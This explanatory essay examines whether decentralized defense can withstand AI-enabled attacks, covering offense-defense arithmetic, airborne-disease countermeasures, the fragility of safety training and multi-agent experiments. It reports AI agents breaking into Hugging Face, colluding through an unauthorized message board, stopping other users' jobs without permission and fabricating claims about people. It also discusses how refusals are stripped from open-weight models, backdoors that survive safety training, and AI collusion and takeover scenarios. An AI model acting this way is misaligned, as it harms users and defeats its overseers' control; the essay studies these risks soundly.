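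AI can help both attackers and defenders, so the balance between them depends on what happens when both increase their efforts. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model this for several kinds of conflict. In their cybersecurity model, a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D. On average, the attacker finds A × (N − D)/N flaws that the defender has missed.

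If there are 10 flaws and each side finds 2, the attacker has on average 1.6 usable flaws that the defender missed. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds 5, then falls to 1.6 if each finds 8 and to zero if both find all 10. Equal increases in effort by both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern:

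- Full defensive coverage of any one point stops attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and does real damage if it succeeds at any one.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. No ship can surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, so more missiles on both sides mean more hits.

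Attacks with pathogens are left to future work, but the conditions suggest how to think about them. If the defense is a separate vaccine for each pathogen, the points to cover are all the pathogens that someone could make, and nobody knows how many there are. If the defense is cleaner air, the points are shared indoor spaces, which are very numerous but finite, and a filter works on viruses that nobody has seen before. General defenses are therefore much more likely to cover every point eventually. However, they reduce infection without stopping it completely, so the first condition holds only roughly.

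Pilz and colleagues note that better AI may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant in practice only if companies invest in defense. If only the attacker invests, the attacker gains the advantage.

### Do defensive costs outgrow offensive ones?

Some opponents of decentralization argue that the resources needed for defense grow exponentially with the number of threats and actors, while those needed for attack grow only linearly. Attackers can concentrate everything on whatever the defender has neglected, for example by starting two pandemics at once. These opponents also cite nuclear missiles, which are faster and cheaper to build than interceptors.

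The missile model that Garfinkel and Dafoe use can test that example. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying the missile it targets, and every missile that gets through hits its target. Ten interceptors against 10 missiles let one through on average. To hold the average at one, the defender needs 200 interceptors against 100 missiles and 3,000 against 1,000. As the attacker's arsenal grows 100-fold, from 10 missiles to 1,000, the defender's must grow 300-fold. Defense gets relatively more expensive, but its cost grows far more slowly than exponentially.

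Defending against more attackers need not be much more expensive either. Suppose that each layer of defense halves an attacker's chance of success, p, regardless of the other layers. If the number of actors grows from 10 to 1,000, the defender has to cut p by a factor of 100 to keep the total risk about the same, which takes about seven more layers. Another hundredfold increase takes roughly seven more. The cost of defense would then rise much more slowly than the number of actors. This is optimistic, because a clever attacker will look for a method that gets past several layers at once.

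Defense becomes harder as the number of different threats grows. If 50 possible weapons each require their own countermeasure, and each countermeasure costs as much as building the weapon, full protection costs 50 times as much as one attack. That cost grows linearly with the number of weapons, but it may still be unaffordable. Two simultaneous pandemics would double the work of vaccine makers and could overwhelm hospitals, although the same air filters would work against both. Defense costs therefore don't grow exponentially in general, but the attacker has a large advantage wherever defenders need a separate countermeasure for each threat.

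### Buterin's arithmetic for airborne disease

80,000 Hours interviewer Rob Wiblin suggested that biology may be harder to defend than software because nobody can rewrite the human body the way programmers can fix a vulnerable program. Cleaning the air partly avoids this problem because it changes buildings instead of people.

In his reply to "AI 2027", Buterin combines three measures against airborne disease. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light cut transmission 4-fold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can isolate, cut it another 3-fold. Strengthening the immune defenses of the nose, throat and lungs cuts it by a further factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make an 18-fold reduction. Buterin gives the total as "perhaps 10-20x" and says that it would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

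An outbreak grows if its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. For measles in a population without immunity, 15 is within the usual range. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to 0.83, but a 10-fold cut would reduce it only to 1.5. The claim about measles is therefore true only toward the top of Buterin's range.

These two results imply very different outbreaks. At 0.83, each chain of infection eventually ends, and if an attacker infected 1,000 people directly, the expected total would be about 6,000 cases. At 1.5, the standard epidemic model, in which people mix evenly and gain immunity after infection, predicts that about 58% of the population would eventually catch the disease if nothing else changed.

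But even a 10-fold cut in transmission would leave valuable time to respond. If each round of infections takes five days, an outbreak with a reproduction number of 15 grows from 100 new cases per round to a million in about 17 days. At 1.5, the same growth takes nearly four months. 80,000 Hours reported that Buterin hoped for a system that could detect a virus, read its genetic sequence and produce a vaccine within a few days. With slower spread, such a system could still work even if its first few attempts failed.

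The figure for air filtering is also uncertain. In that interview, Buterin imagined filters that would clear a typical particle from a room in about a minute instead of an hour. He thought this might bring the reproduction number down from 18 to 9 "or even less". If filtering gives this 2-fold cut instead of a 4-fold one, the three measures together give a 9-fold cut, and the measles-like disease still spreads, with a reproduction number of 1.7. All his numbers are rough estimates of what might be possible, not results anyone has achieved, and he expects better technology to beat them.

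### How partial adoption shrinks the effect

The 18-fold figure assumes that each measure applies wherever people catch the disease. If a measure cuts transmission k-fold but covers only a share c of it, the fraction of transmission that remains is 1 − c + c/k. For the 4-fold air measure at half coverage, that is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, so transmission falls only 1.6-fold. The table applies the same formula to all three measures, for a disease that starts at 15.

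| Share covered by each measure | Cleaner air | Testing | Immunity | Combined cut | People infected by each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 18 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Each measure would have to cover about 97% of transmission to bring this disease below one new infection per case. A less contagious disease is much easier to stop. If each case would otherwise infect 3 others, measures that each cover half of transmission bring that number almost to 1.

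The table also assumes that the gaps in the three measures fall in different places. But the same rich and careful communities may adopt all three while others adopt none. If all the protection goes to the same half of transmission, the three measures together cut transmission only 1.9-fold, and each case infects 7.9 others.

Adoption on that scale would also take time. Firefox can send its users a fix within a week, but someone has to visit every building that needs a filter. Private incentives are weak as well, because a restaurant owner who installs filters pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, while the rest goes to people whom the customers would have infected elsewhere.

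Experience since Covid is not encouraging. Buterin complained in the 80,000 Hours interview that vaccine programs had stalled and that many people supported clean indoor air in theory but little was being done about it. He thought many such measures would need at most $5 billion of government money and no coercion. Yudkowsky, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, wrote that even Covid hadn't led governments to invest heavily in fast defenses or to shut down laboratory work that makes pathogens more dangerous. Another commenter, Viliam, guessed that fewer than 1% of people would prepare on the timeline of "AI 2027". If their precautions covered 1% of transmission, the spread of the disease would fall by less than 1%.

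Buterin accepts that people are slow to install defenses today, but replies that a world with superhuman AI would also have AI to install them. Demski objects in the same discussion that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one hostile coalition. Those AIs could fail to produce the defenses that matter, or produce poor ones.

Tom Davidson thought it would be risky for the AIs to deliberately neglect promising defenses, because human experts could draw up their own list and an AI that had missed an obvious one would look suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that the AIs could make a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them, and that people would never agree that this proved bad intent. Davidson conceded that the company probably wouldn't put that much effort into checking. Installing basic air filters before AI becomes that capable avoids much of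 the problem, since people can test the filters without trusting an AI's account.

### How close attackers and defenders are

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which mostly covers models from 2025, finds that AI matches or beats experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In one study, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon.

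It is less clear how much this helps an attacker in practice. Early experiments that compared people using AI with people using only the internet found small effects or none. Most of these experiments were too small to detect a modest difference, and the models they tested are now out of date. A more recent experiment found that AI without safeguards helped substantially with harmless tasks that stand in for steps in acquiring a weapon. But getting equipment and materials and doing difficult laboratory work are still obstacles for a novice. Researchers also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have the skills. If it mainly helps experts, the number of dangerous actors may stay small while p rises for each of them.

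Specialized biological AI tools may spread dangerous capabilities even faster than chatbots. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, which is about one in seven of all the highest-performing tools. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. People can also remove many safeguards from open-weight models.

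One AI tool designed a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues that the world still has time to build layered defenses before anyone demonstrates an effective AI-enabled weapon.

*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases don't show that any of the users could have built a weapon, or that all of them meant harm. But Anthropic could find them because it runs Claude on its own systems, whereas nobody would have seen the same requests to an open-weight model on a private computer.

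Withholding biological knowledge would also hurt defenders. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). Cleaner air and early detection are harder to misuse, so they suit a strategy that depends on spreading capability.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes both among the measures that could reduce biological risk, along with drugs that work against many viruses and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. It predicts that better biosecurity will reduce the risk at least partly. The evidence shows AI's biological abilities spreading within months, while the most general defense, cleaner air, depends on changing buildings worldwide. It doesn't show that an engineered pandemic is undefendable.

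### Would partial protection deter an attack?

Buterin doesn't claim that his measures would make an AI-driven biological war safe. He relies partly on the risk of failure to deter an AI that has something to lose.

The less an attacker values its present position, the stronger defenses must be to deter it. Suppose an AI values complete control at 1, its present position at 0.8 and the aftermath of a failed attack at 0. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 80%, so defenses that stop one attack in four would be enough to deter it. If it expects people to shut it down soon and values its present position at only 0.1, defenses would have to stop nine attacks in ten. A terrorist who sees nothing worth keeping in the present world would attack however small the chance of success.

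Governments could also strengthen deterrence by making attacks less useful. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for doing this in the United States. It covers detection, response, recovery and attribution, which is the ability to work out who caused an outbreak. Attribution matters because an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. The framework treats Covid-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in disease monitoring. It is much better suited to deterring a hostile state than a small group that wants mass death.

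Buterin also sets out to show less than the strategy needs. He is answering a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone at once. An attack that killed a tenth of humanity would fall short of that scenario but would still be a catastrophe.

### Can strong defenses make up for a weak one?

Buterin replied to Dai that one domain favoring attackers isn't enough to defeat the strategy, because domains that favor defenders can compensate. He told 80,000 Hours that this had happened many times. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

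A strong defense in one area can make up for a weak one in another when an attack has to get past both. If a hostile AI must break into a laboratory's computers before it can make a pathogen, good cybersecurity also protects against disease. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of succeeding at the biology and an independent 10% chance of succeeding at the hacking. If it needs both, the attack has a 5% chance of success. If either is enough, the chance is 55%. Strong cybersecurity does not stop a group that already has its own laboratory and an open-weight model.

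Stronger defense in one place can even make an attack elsewhere more likely. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* illustrates this with an imaginary country that builds impenetrable border walls to keep out an invading army. Another neighbor has contagious weapons that it has never used, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people, but the walls remove much of that fear.

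In the example, attacking with an army now costs three times as much as defending against one, while defending against the biological attack costs 50 times as much as launching it. The geometric average of the two ratios favors attackers by about four to one. That average may understate their advantage, because a country that one attack can destroy gains little from being safe against the other. The Course Correct still argues that some defensive technology is valuable, especially against lone bioterrorists, where it is clear who the defender is. Defenses that every country shares, such as cleaner air, also don't make one side feel safe enough to strike.

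Buterin says his biological argument doesn't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. He expects both to act too slowly or messily to produce the sudden victory in "AI 2027", and thinks it is easier to see how to defend against them. But he doesn't work out those defenses, and cutting transmission between people would do little against threats that don't need people to spread.

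If one of these weapons proved cheap and impossible to stop, the remaining protection would be to limit who could build it. Buterin leaves room for that, having told 80,000 Hours that he was open to slowing down specific sectors if the next decade showed it to be necessary. Someone would have to enforce the limit everywhere, including on people who already had the AI to get around it.

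## Does easy alignment protect everyone, or also serve attackers?

Easy alignment protects people from AI systems that disobey, but it also gives attackers the same dependable help as everyone else. Developers can already get a single AI to do roughly what its user wants on most ordinary tasks. There is much less evidence that every developer could afford to do this with far more capable systems. The least supported hope is that an open-weight model will stay harmless after somebody modifies it.

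### Three meanings of "easy"

People who call alignment easy may mean that an AI tries to do what its user wants, that every serious developer can afford the methods, or that a model keeps its good behavior when someone else retrains it.

The evidence is strongest for obedience. *Alignment will happen by default*, a forum essay, argues that it is "basically happening", because models remain nice and somewhat naive even as developers train them harder. That description fits everyday chatbots better than the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, but most users get most of what they ask for.

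The evidence on how much time and effort alignment takes is weaker. Kokotajlo is only guessing that it will delay a company by more than three months, and his guess concerns systems that don't exist yet. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an encouraging result from adding more text about well-behaved AI to the data from which a model first learns. After identical later training, the model trained with the extra text gave misaligned answers to 9% of test questions, compared with 34% for a model trained without it. Any company that trains its own models from scratch could copy the method, but a company that starts from somebody else's open-weight model could not, because the first stage of training is already over.

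A model can remain obedient even when its restrictions aren't durable. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model that helps with everything except weapons, and someone retrains it to help with weapons too. The retrained model is more obedient than the original. A commenter on Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) likewise argues that whoever holds a model with good values can easily turn it into one that simply follows orders, with little loss of ability.

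A decentralized strategy therefore needs more than obedient models. Either their refusals must survive modification, or defenses must hold when refusals fail. Durable refusals could also block legitimate work, as guardrails did when they blocked Hugging Face's own investigation.

### Why safety training comes off

After pretraining, developers post-train a model to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes the result as closer to a "shallow behavioral gloss" than to something people should trust when the stakes are high.

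*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects the evidence for this. In earlier experiments, retraining a model on as few as ten hostile examples made it stop refusing. Safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, so little prevents a model from complying once it has begun an answer without refusing. Refusal can also depend on a single direction in the model's internal activity, which anyone with the parameters can suppress.

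Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, model the reversal mathematically by splitting the effect of further training into two forces. The driving force depends on whether the new examples favor aligned or misaligned answers. The rebound force, which can undo earlier alignment, depends on how aligned the model already is and how narrowly its answers are concentrated.

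Bad behavior can be much harder to remove. *Beyond Safe Data* also cites work in which researchers planted backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off) that survived standard safety training. A hospital that downloads a tampered model may therefore be unable to repair it, even though an attacker can easily strip the refusals from a good one.

The best evidence that safeguards can survive retraining comes from removing dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on data from which texts on dangerous biology had been filtered out. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens (pieces of text), and the filtering did not reduce their general abilities. But filtering does not give a model good values, and a model that can search the internet may find the missing information there. Filtering also suits biology better than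 hacking. Few defenders need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but software maintainers need the same skill at finding flaws that attackers do.

### How easy alignment helps defenders

Alignment methods spread when they are cheap to use. The standard way to make a chatbot behave has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a published method in which people rate answers and training favors the ones they prefer. Anthropic later published a variant, Constitutional AI, in which an AI does the rating, so a smaller company needs fewer paid raters.

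Trustworthy AI could also check flaw reports for volunteer maintainers and install fixes for hospitals, neither of whom can keep up now. But this only works if the AI's owner can safely give it control of important systems. A misaligned AI with that control could do as much damage to a hospital as an intruder.

The same idea could make alignment itself easier. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes first creating AIs at about human level that people can trust with very broad powers, then directing them to solve the rest of the alignment problem. People would then have to align only the human-level AIs, and those AIs would work out how to align superintelligence.

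A slow takeoff gives developers more chances to learn from weaker systems. Herd expects early general AI to follow instructions, partly because this is easier than giving it good values and partly because the people in charge like power. He thinks instruction-following leaves room for mistakes, because developers can ask the system about its own alignment, tell it to stop, and retrain it. They would need time between generations of systems to do this, and competition tends to shorten that time.

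Even this hopeful route conflicts with diffusion. In *Intent alignment as a stepping stone to value alignment*, Herd proposes using obedient AI to work out how to build AI with good values. He accepts that the plan requires limiting the spread of general AI. He thinks humanity might survive with a handful of such systems under different human controllers, but not indefinitely.

### When the user is the attacker

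Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe alignment as a match between an AI's goals and those of some group, the alignment target. If the target is one company or one user, alignment doesn't take anyone else's interests into account, and a closer match lets the AI do more against those interests.

Reliability matters most for long plans. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if the AI gets any of them wrong. If the AI has a 90% chance of doing what its user wants at each step, the attack succeeds 12% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds 82% of the time. Even with the less reliable AI, an attacker who can try ten times has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. Unreliable AI therefore offers little protection against hackers, who can try again within the hour. It offers more protection against someone growing a virus, because each attempt is slow and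 risks discovery.

The developers of constitutional AI, quoted by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". How much an alignment method helps an attacker depends on the attacker's access to the model. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to get past its refusals with prompts. Retraining a model requires either its parameters or a service that lets customers adjust it. Directly editing a model's internal activity requires the parameters, which open-weight publishers give to everyone.

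Alignment doesn't have to help attackers. An AI perfectly aligned with everyone whose interests matter would take an attacker's potential victims into account. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also suggest giving AIs goals that end when the task is done, such as "have fun tonight" instead of "maximize pleasure", because an AI with a limited goal has less reason to seek power. Partial alignment might prevent a takeover while leaving the AI too unreliable to carry out an elaborate crime, but it could also prevent neither.

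But an AI aligned with everyone's interests will sometimes refuse its own user, so it can't be the loyal local AI that Buterin wants people to have.

### Nielsen's case against making alignment the goal

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, goes further in *ASI existential risk* (2025) and argues that much alignment work makes catastrophe more likely. He thinks the main danger is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) confers, whoever wields it.

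His argument starts with the possibility of a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to end humanity. Nobody knows whether one exists. If one does, AI that speeds up science will probably help someone find it, because the same understanding of nature can be used for good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors, much of modern medicine and nuclear weapons.

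Guardrails might keep the recipe from people who would use it, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and attacked people with sarin. But Nielsen thinks guardrails are harder to build than the systems they restrain, because "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal that anyone can pursue, while people disagree about which truths an AI should withhold. Armies, open-source groups and idealists would each choose differently. He therefore calls alignment "intrinsically an unstable situation, ripe for proliferation". He cites a 2023 study in which a few hundred dollars of retraining made an open model much more helpful with pandemic agents.

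Companies pay for alignment because customers want well-behaved products. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough to become a huge success, and that success set off a race, so alignment also speeds up the arrival of dangerous abilities. Meanwhile, the market doesn't pay enough for protection that benefits everybody. Fire safety required such protection as well as safer matches. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on protection against fire, much of it built invisibly into buildings, and still lost $55 billion.

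Nielsen supports d/acc, though he can't see a complete path by which it would work. He suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. If he is right, easy alignment helps to meet one of the four conditions but makes two others harder to meet, because it attracts money that speeds up takeoff and gives many people dependable AI before anyone has paid for the defenses.

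Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, aligning it is the goal. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only part of making the world safe, and a part that companies will fund anyway. He added that alignment work has probably brought superintelligence closer while making it less likely that a single system will dominate. Byrnes's objection applies less to a decentralized strategy, which aims to prevent such dominance.

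In a forum discussion of *ASI existential risk*, one reader objected that AI could be aligned to a rule against developing technology that human institutions can't handle. People have often foreseen such dangers early, as they have with mirror life. The rule could work for a company that keeps its model to itself, but it fails if someone can retrain a copy to ignore it.

Another reader argued that imperfect defenses like d/acc give only temporary protection, whereas a truly aligned superintelligence would be a lasting solution. The same reader thought the superintelligence would have to dissolve existing governments, which would resist. This is an argument for a single guardian, and it carries all the difficulties of installing one. A third reader thought AI could do decades of alignment research in months, which would make Nielsen's advice to work on other things seem premature.

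The most damaging objection is that AI could kill everyone without any recipe for ruin. If AIs ran most of the robots and infrastructure, and all colluded, they could cut people off from food and power. Nielsen says that whether AI escapes human control is not fundamental to the danger. That claim seems too strong for a strategy that gives everyone AI, because the strategy would fail if those AIs turned on their owners together.

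He may also overestimate how well the market supplies alignment. Customers notice when a chatbot is rude, but they can't see how an unreleased model behaves during a long test inside a company. OpenAI's worst incidents of 2026 involved such models.

### Would anyone have a rival AI to trust?

Buterin's reply to "AI 2027" assumes that when one AI turns hostile, other people will have AIs good enough to help them resist it. Kokotajlo asked where those AIs would come from. In the scenario, the leading American company's only serious rival is a Chinese developer that has raced just as hard and also ended up with misaligned systems. American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese AI to advise them anyway. Kokotajlo imagines that the leading companies buy, absorb or crush the smaller ones during 2028. In his view, somebody might still learn to align a human-level AI that year, but it would be too late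 to matter.

Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario with him, thought it might matter more whether people could tell by then if an AI was aligned. A superhuman AI would have to keep them from finding a working test, which might be hard if it were only somewhat superhuman.

Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He concluded that if Buterin is right that defenders can manage with a slightly weaker AI, a world in which just one company solves alignment is much safer than it looks. He saw this as a reason not to merge every company into one project.

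Having separate companies helps only to the extent that their failures are independent. If five developers each have a 30% chance of success and their results are unrelated, there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all use the same methods and succeed or fail together, the chance is 30%. Abram Demski's point about similar training methods and data suggests that the true figure is between the two.

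Lukas Finnveden considered the case in which every developer fails at alignment. He agreed that governments might buy military AI from several companies so that no single system controlled all the weapons, but said that AIs with entirely separate histories could still all be misaligned and work together. Kokotajlo doubted that the United States would even keep its military AI separate, because doing so would slow it down in competition with China.

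Davidson thought one of the AIs might instead inform on the others for a reward, since people have some advantages in bargaining. People can use courts and contracts that they are committed to upholding, while AIs plotting to lie and break the law have little reason to believe each other's promises. Revolutionaries often turn on each other for similar reasons.

Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that three AIs that took over together might each get a third of the future, while humanity could offer one of them 80% to fight the other two. If that AI values shares in proportion to their size, it does better by informing on the others whenever the chance that people keep their promise is more than 42% of the chance that the plot succeeds and its partners share fairly. If people offer only 10%, the first chance must be more than 3.3 times the second, which is impossible once the second exceeds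 30%.

Finnveden doubted that people would credibly offer such large shares. Davidson replied that they might not have to, since an AI might care little about getting more once it had plenty. If an AI values getting a tenth of the future 90% as much as getting a third, a human promise of a tenth needs to be only 1.1 times as reliable as a plot that offers a third.

Thane Ruthenis rejected bargaining with a superintelligence because he thought people couldn't enforce a deal. It would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful, he argued, and any tools it gave them for checking its honesty would contain hidden flaws. Finnveden supported trying to make deals, but thought people would be unable to judge which AIs were lying once the AIs became capable enough. He put the chance that people would make deals below 50%, even if deals could prevent a takeover.

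Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making deals while humans might not. He still thought a few people could make a credible offer without waiting for the rest of humanity, and that some evidence of a plot, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of a company's computers, would be easy to understand.

They disagree mostly about how far ahead of people the AIs would be. Informing works only while people can check what an informer tells them. A slow takeoff would lengthen that period, and a fast one could end it before anyone had made an offer.

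### How groups of AI agents behave

AI agents have already colluded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through an unauthorized message board. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports that most of the activity came from a single internal model, so the case provides little evidence about collusion between AIs from different companies. METR's report also describes an agent that declined to take part because it recognized the attack as malicious. This slightly supports Davidson's argument, which depends on agents exposing plots as well as staying out of them.

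Agents can also fail together without plotting. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents running on the same model each chose where to send a job. A group could finish eight jobs if it sent at least six to one destination and at least two to the other. When all nine agents saw the same extra number in their instructions, agents in the same group reacted alike, and none of the 24 groups finished eight jobs. When each agent in a group saw a different number, nine groups did. Agents that think alike can all neglect the same thing, which weakens a strategy that relies on them to check one another.

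In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a well-behaved AI stays well-behaved in a team. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. They did this for five models and ran most combinations of model and setup about 30 times.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them would cost at least $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget.

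With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gaps were 36 and 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 1 to 5 points for the other two models. On the second task, recommending news articles that were popular but not misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points.

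A developer who had tested only single agents, or only the weaker models on the sepsis task, would have missed the largest failure. This weakens the hope that a slow takeoff will let developers learn all they need from earlier systems.

The sepsis gap came mostly from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group assumes a problem is someone else's. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Those three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap, but much less of the gap in the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anything, and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

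These agents at least shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person, which is closer to what a decentralized strategy would involve. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each scenario, they compared one agent that served everybody with a team of agents that each served one user and could talk to each other. The table shows average results for two Anthropic models in three of the settings.

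| Setting | Opus 5, one shared agent | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar (share of urgent cases handled well) | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

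In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the shared agent met a particular user's request about twice as often as they did. The assistants usually sent their messages in time, but the agent that placed the order often hadn't read them. The Anthropic agent teams also made up at least one claim about a person in more than half of their runs.

Larger teams did worse. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents also stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, but the users whose jobs were stopped would probably not consider themselves well served.

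These results don't show that a single guardian would be better. The shared agent was honest and served everyone, and the scores leave out how separate agents might protect people from a shared agent that was dishonest and served only some of them. The requests also conflicted only mildly, and nobody was trying to do harm. But even obedient agents wasted much of the value their users could have had together.

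Some of the remedies fit a decentralized world better than others. A lead agent improved results in the computing setting, but independent users may never agree on one. In the clinic setting, Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent the same rules, such as not putting off an urgent patient. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%. In the assistant setting, the researchers reran episodes that Opus 5 teams had failed, with software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. The teams then met the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the block. Users could adopt rules like these without putting anyone in charge, although somebody would still have to write them and get every developer's agents to follow them.

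## If all four conditions hold at first, will they last?

A decentralized strategy needs its four conditions to keep holding, because it has no guardian to restore them. It can survive some lapses. During the PHP emergency, website operators around the world patched their servers with nobody in command. But nobody can reverse an extinction or a completed takeover, and even a small yearly chance of either adds up over time.

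### How a small yearly risk adds up

If the chance of an irrecoverable failure is 2% a year, the chance of getting through 30 years without one is 0.98^30, or about 55%. A 2% annual risk could come from one serious lapse every five years on average, with people repairing nine lapses out of ten. The table shows the chance of survival at several levels of annual risk.

| Yearly risk | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
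|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Any constant yearly risk of failure makes failure almost certain eventually, but a falling risk need not. If the risk starts at 2% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the chance of never failing is 82%. The strategy can therefore last even if the early years are risky, as long as the risk falls fast enough.

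A slower takeoff gives people more time to prepare, but it also exposes them to the dangers of takeoff for longer. A five-year takeoff with a 6% yearly risk leaves a 73% chance of getting through. Stretching it to ten years raises that chance only if the extra preparation cuts the yearly risk to less than about 3%. At 4% the chance falls to 66%, and at 2% it rises to 82%. This comparison assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does. If the danger continues as long as many powerful actors compete, the long-run yearly risk matters more than the length of takeoff.

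### The smooth-takeoff argument

The author of *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, expects the danger to grow instead. The essay is aimed at people who hope for a slow, decentralized takeoff with strong defenses, and it grants them most of what they want. Its premises are roughly these:

1. AI improves smoothly, and no government or treaty halts it or takes control of it.
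2. Experiments on near-human AI help developers make somewhat superhuman AI that is fairly nice, but nobody fully solves alignment.
3. Defenses catch and neutralize AIs that try to improve themselves explosively.
4. Many powers coexist, and no coalition dominates.
5. People and AIs can easily copy and modify digital minds.
6. At least one lineage of these minds is "grabby", meaning that it tries to seize as many resources as it can.
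7. The solar system eventually runs out of untapped resources, and rivals have claimed or are contesting everything beyond it.

Natural selection then favors grabby lineages, which gain more resources and leave more descendants, who are grabby too. The author guesses that most biological humans die 10 to 80 years after such a takeoff, but considers 80 very unrealistic. Some people might instead become computer copies of themselves, perhaps without having really agreed to it. The author is moderately confident in this view but acknowledges a lot of uncertainty about the model.

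To illustrate how selection could work, suppose grabby lineages start with 0.1% of all resources and grow 10% more per generation than the others. They hold half of everything after about 72 generations, which takes 72 years if a generation lasts a year but only six if it lasts a month. With monthly generations, their share is only 3% after three years but 99% after ten. If their advantage is 1% instead of 10%, they need about 58 years to reach half, again with monthly generations. The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows that the forecast depends heavily on how fast AIs replace one another and how much restraint slows growth.

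The conclusion depends mainly on three of the seven premises: grabbiness passes from one generation to the next, no coalition can restrain it, and defenders cannot hold what they have against a much larger rival. Easy copying mostly affects the speed of the process, and the exhaustion of resources determines when growth has to come at someone else's expense.

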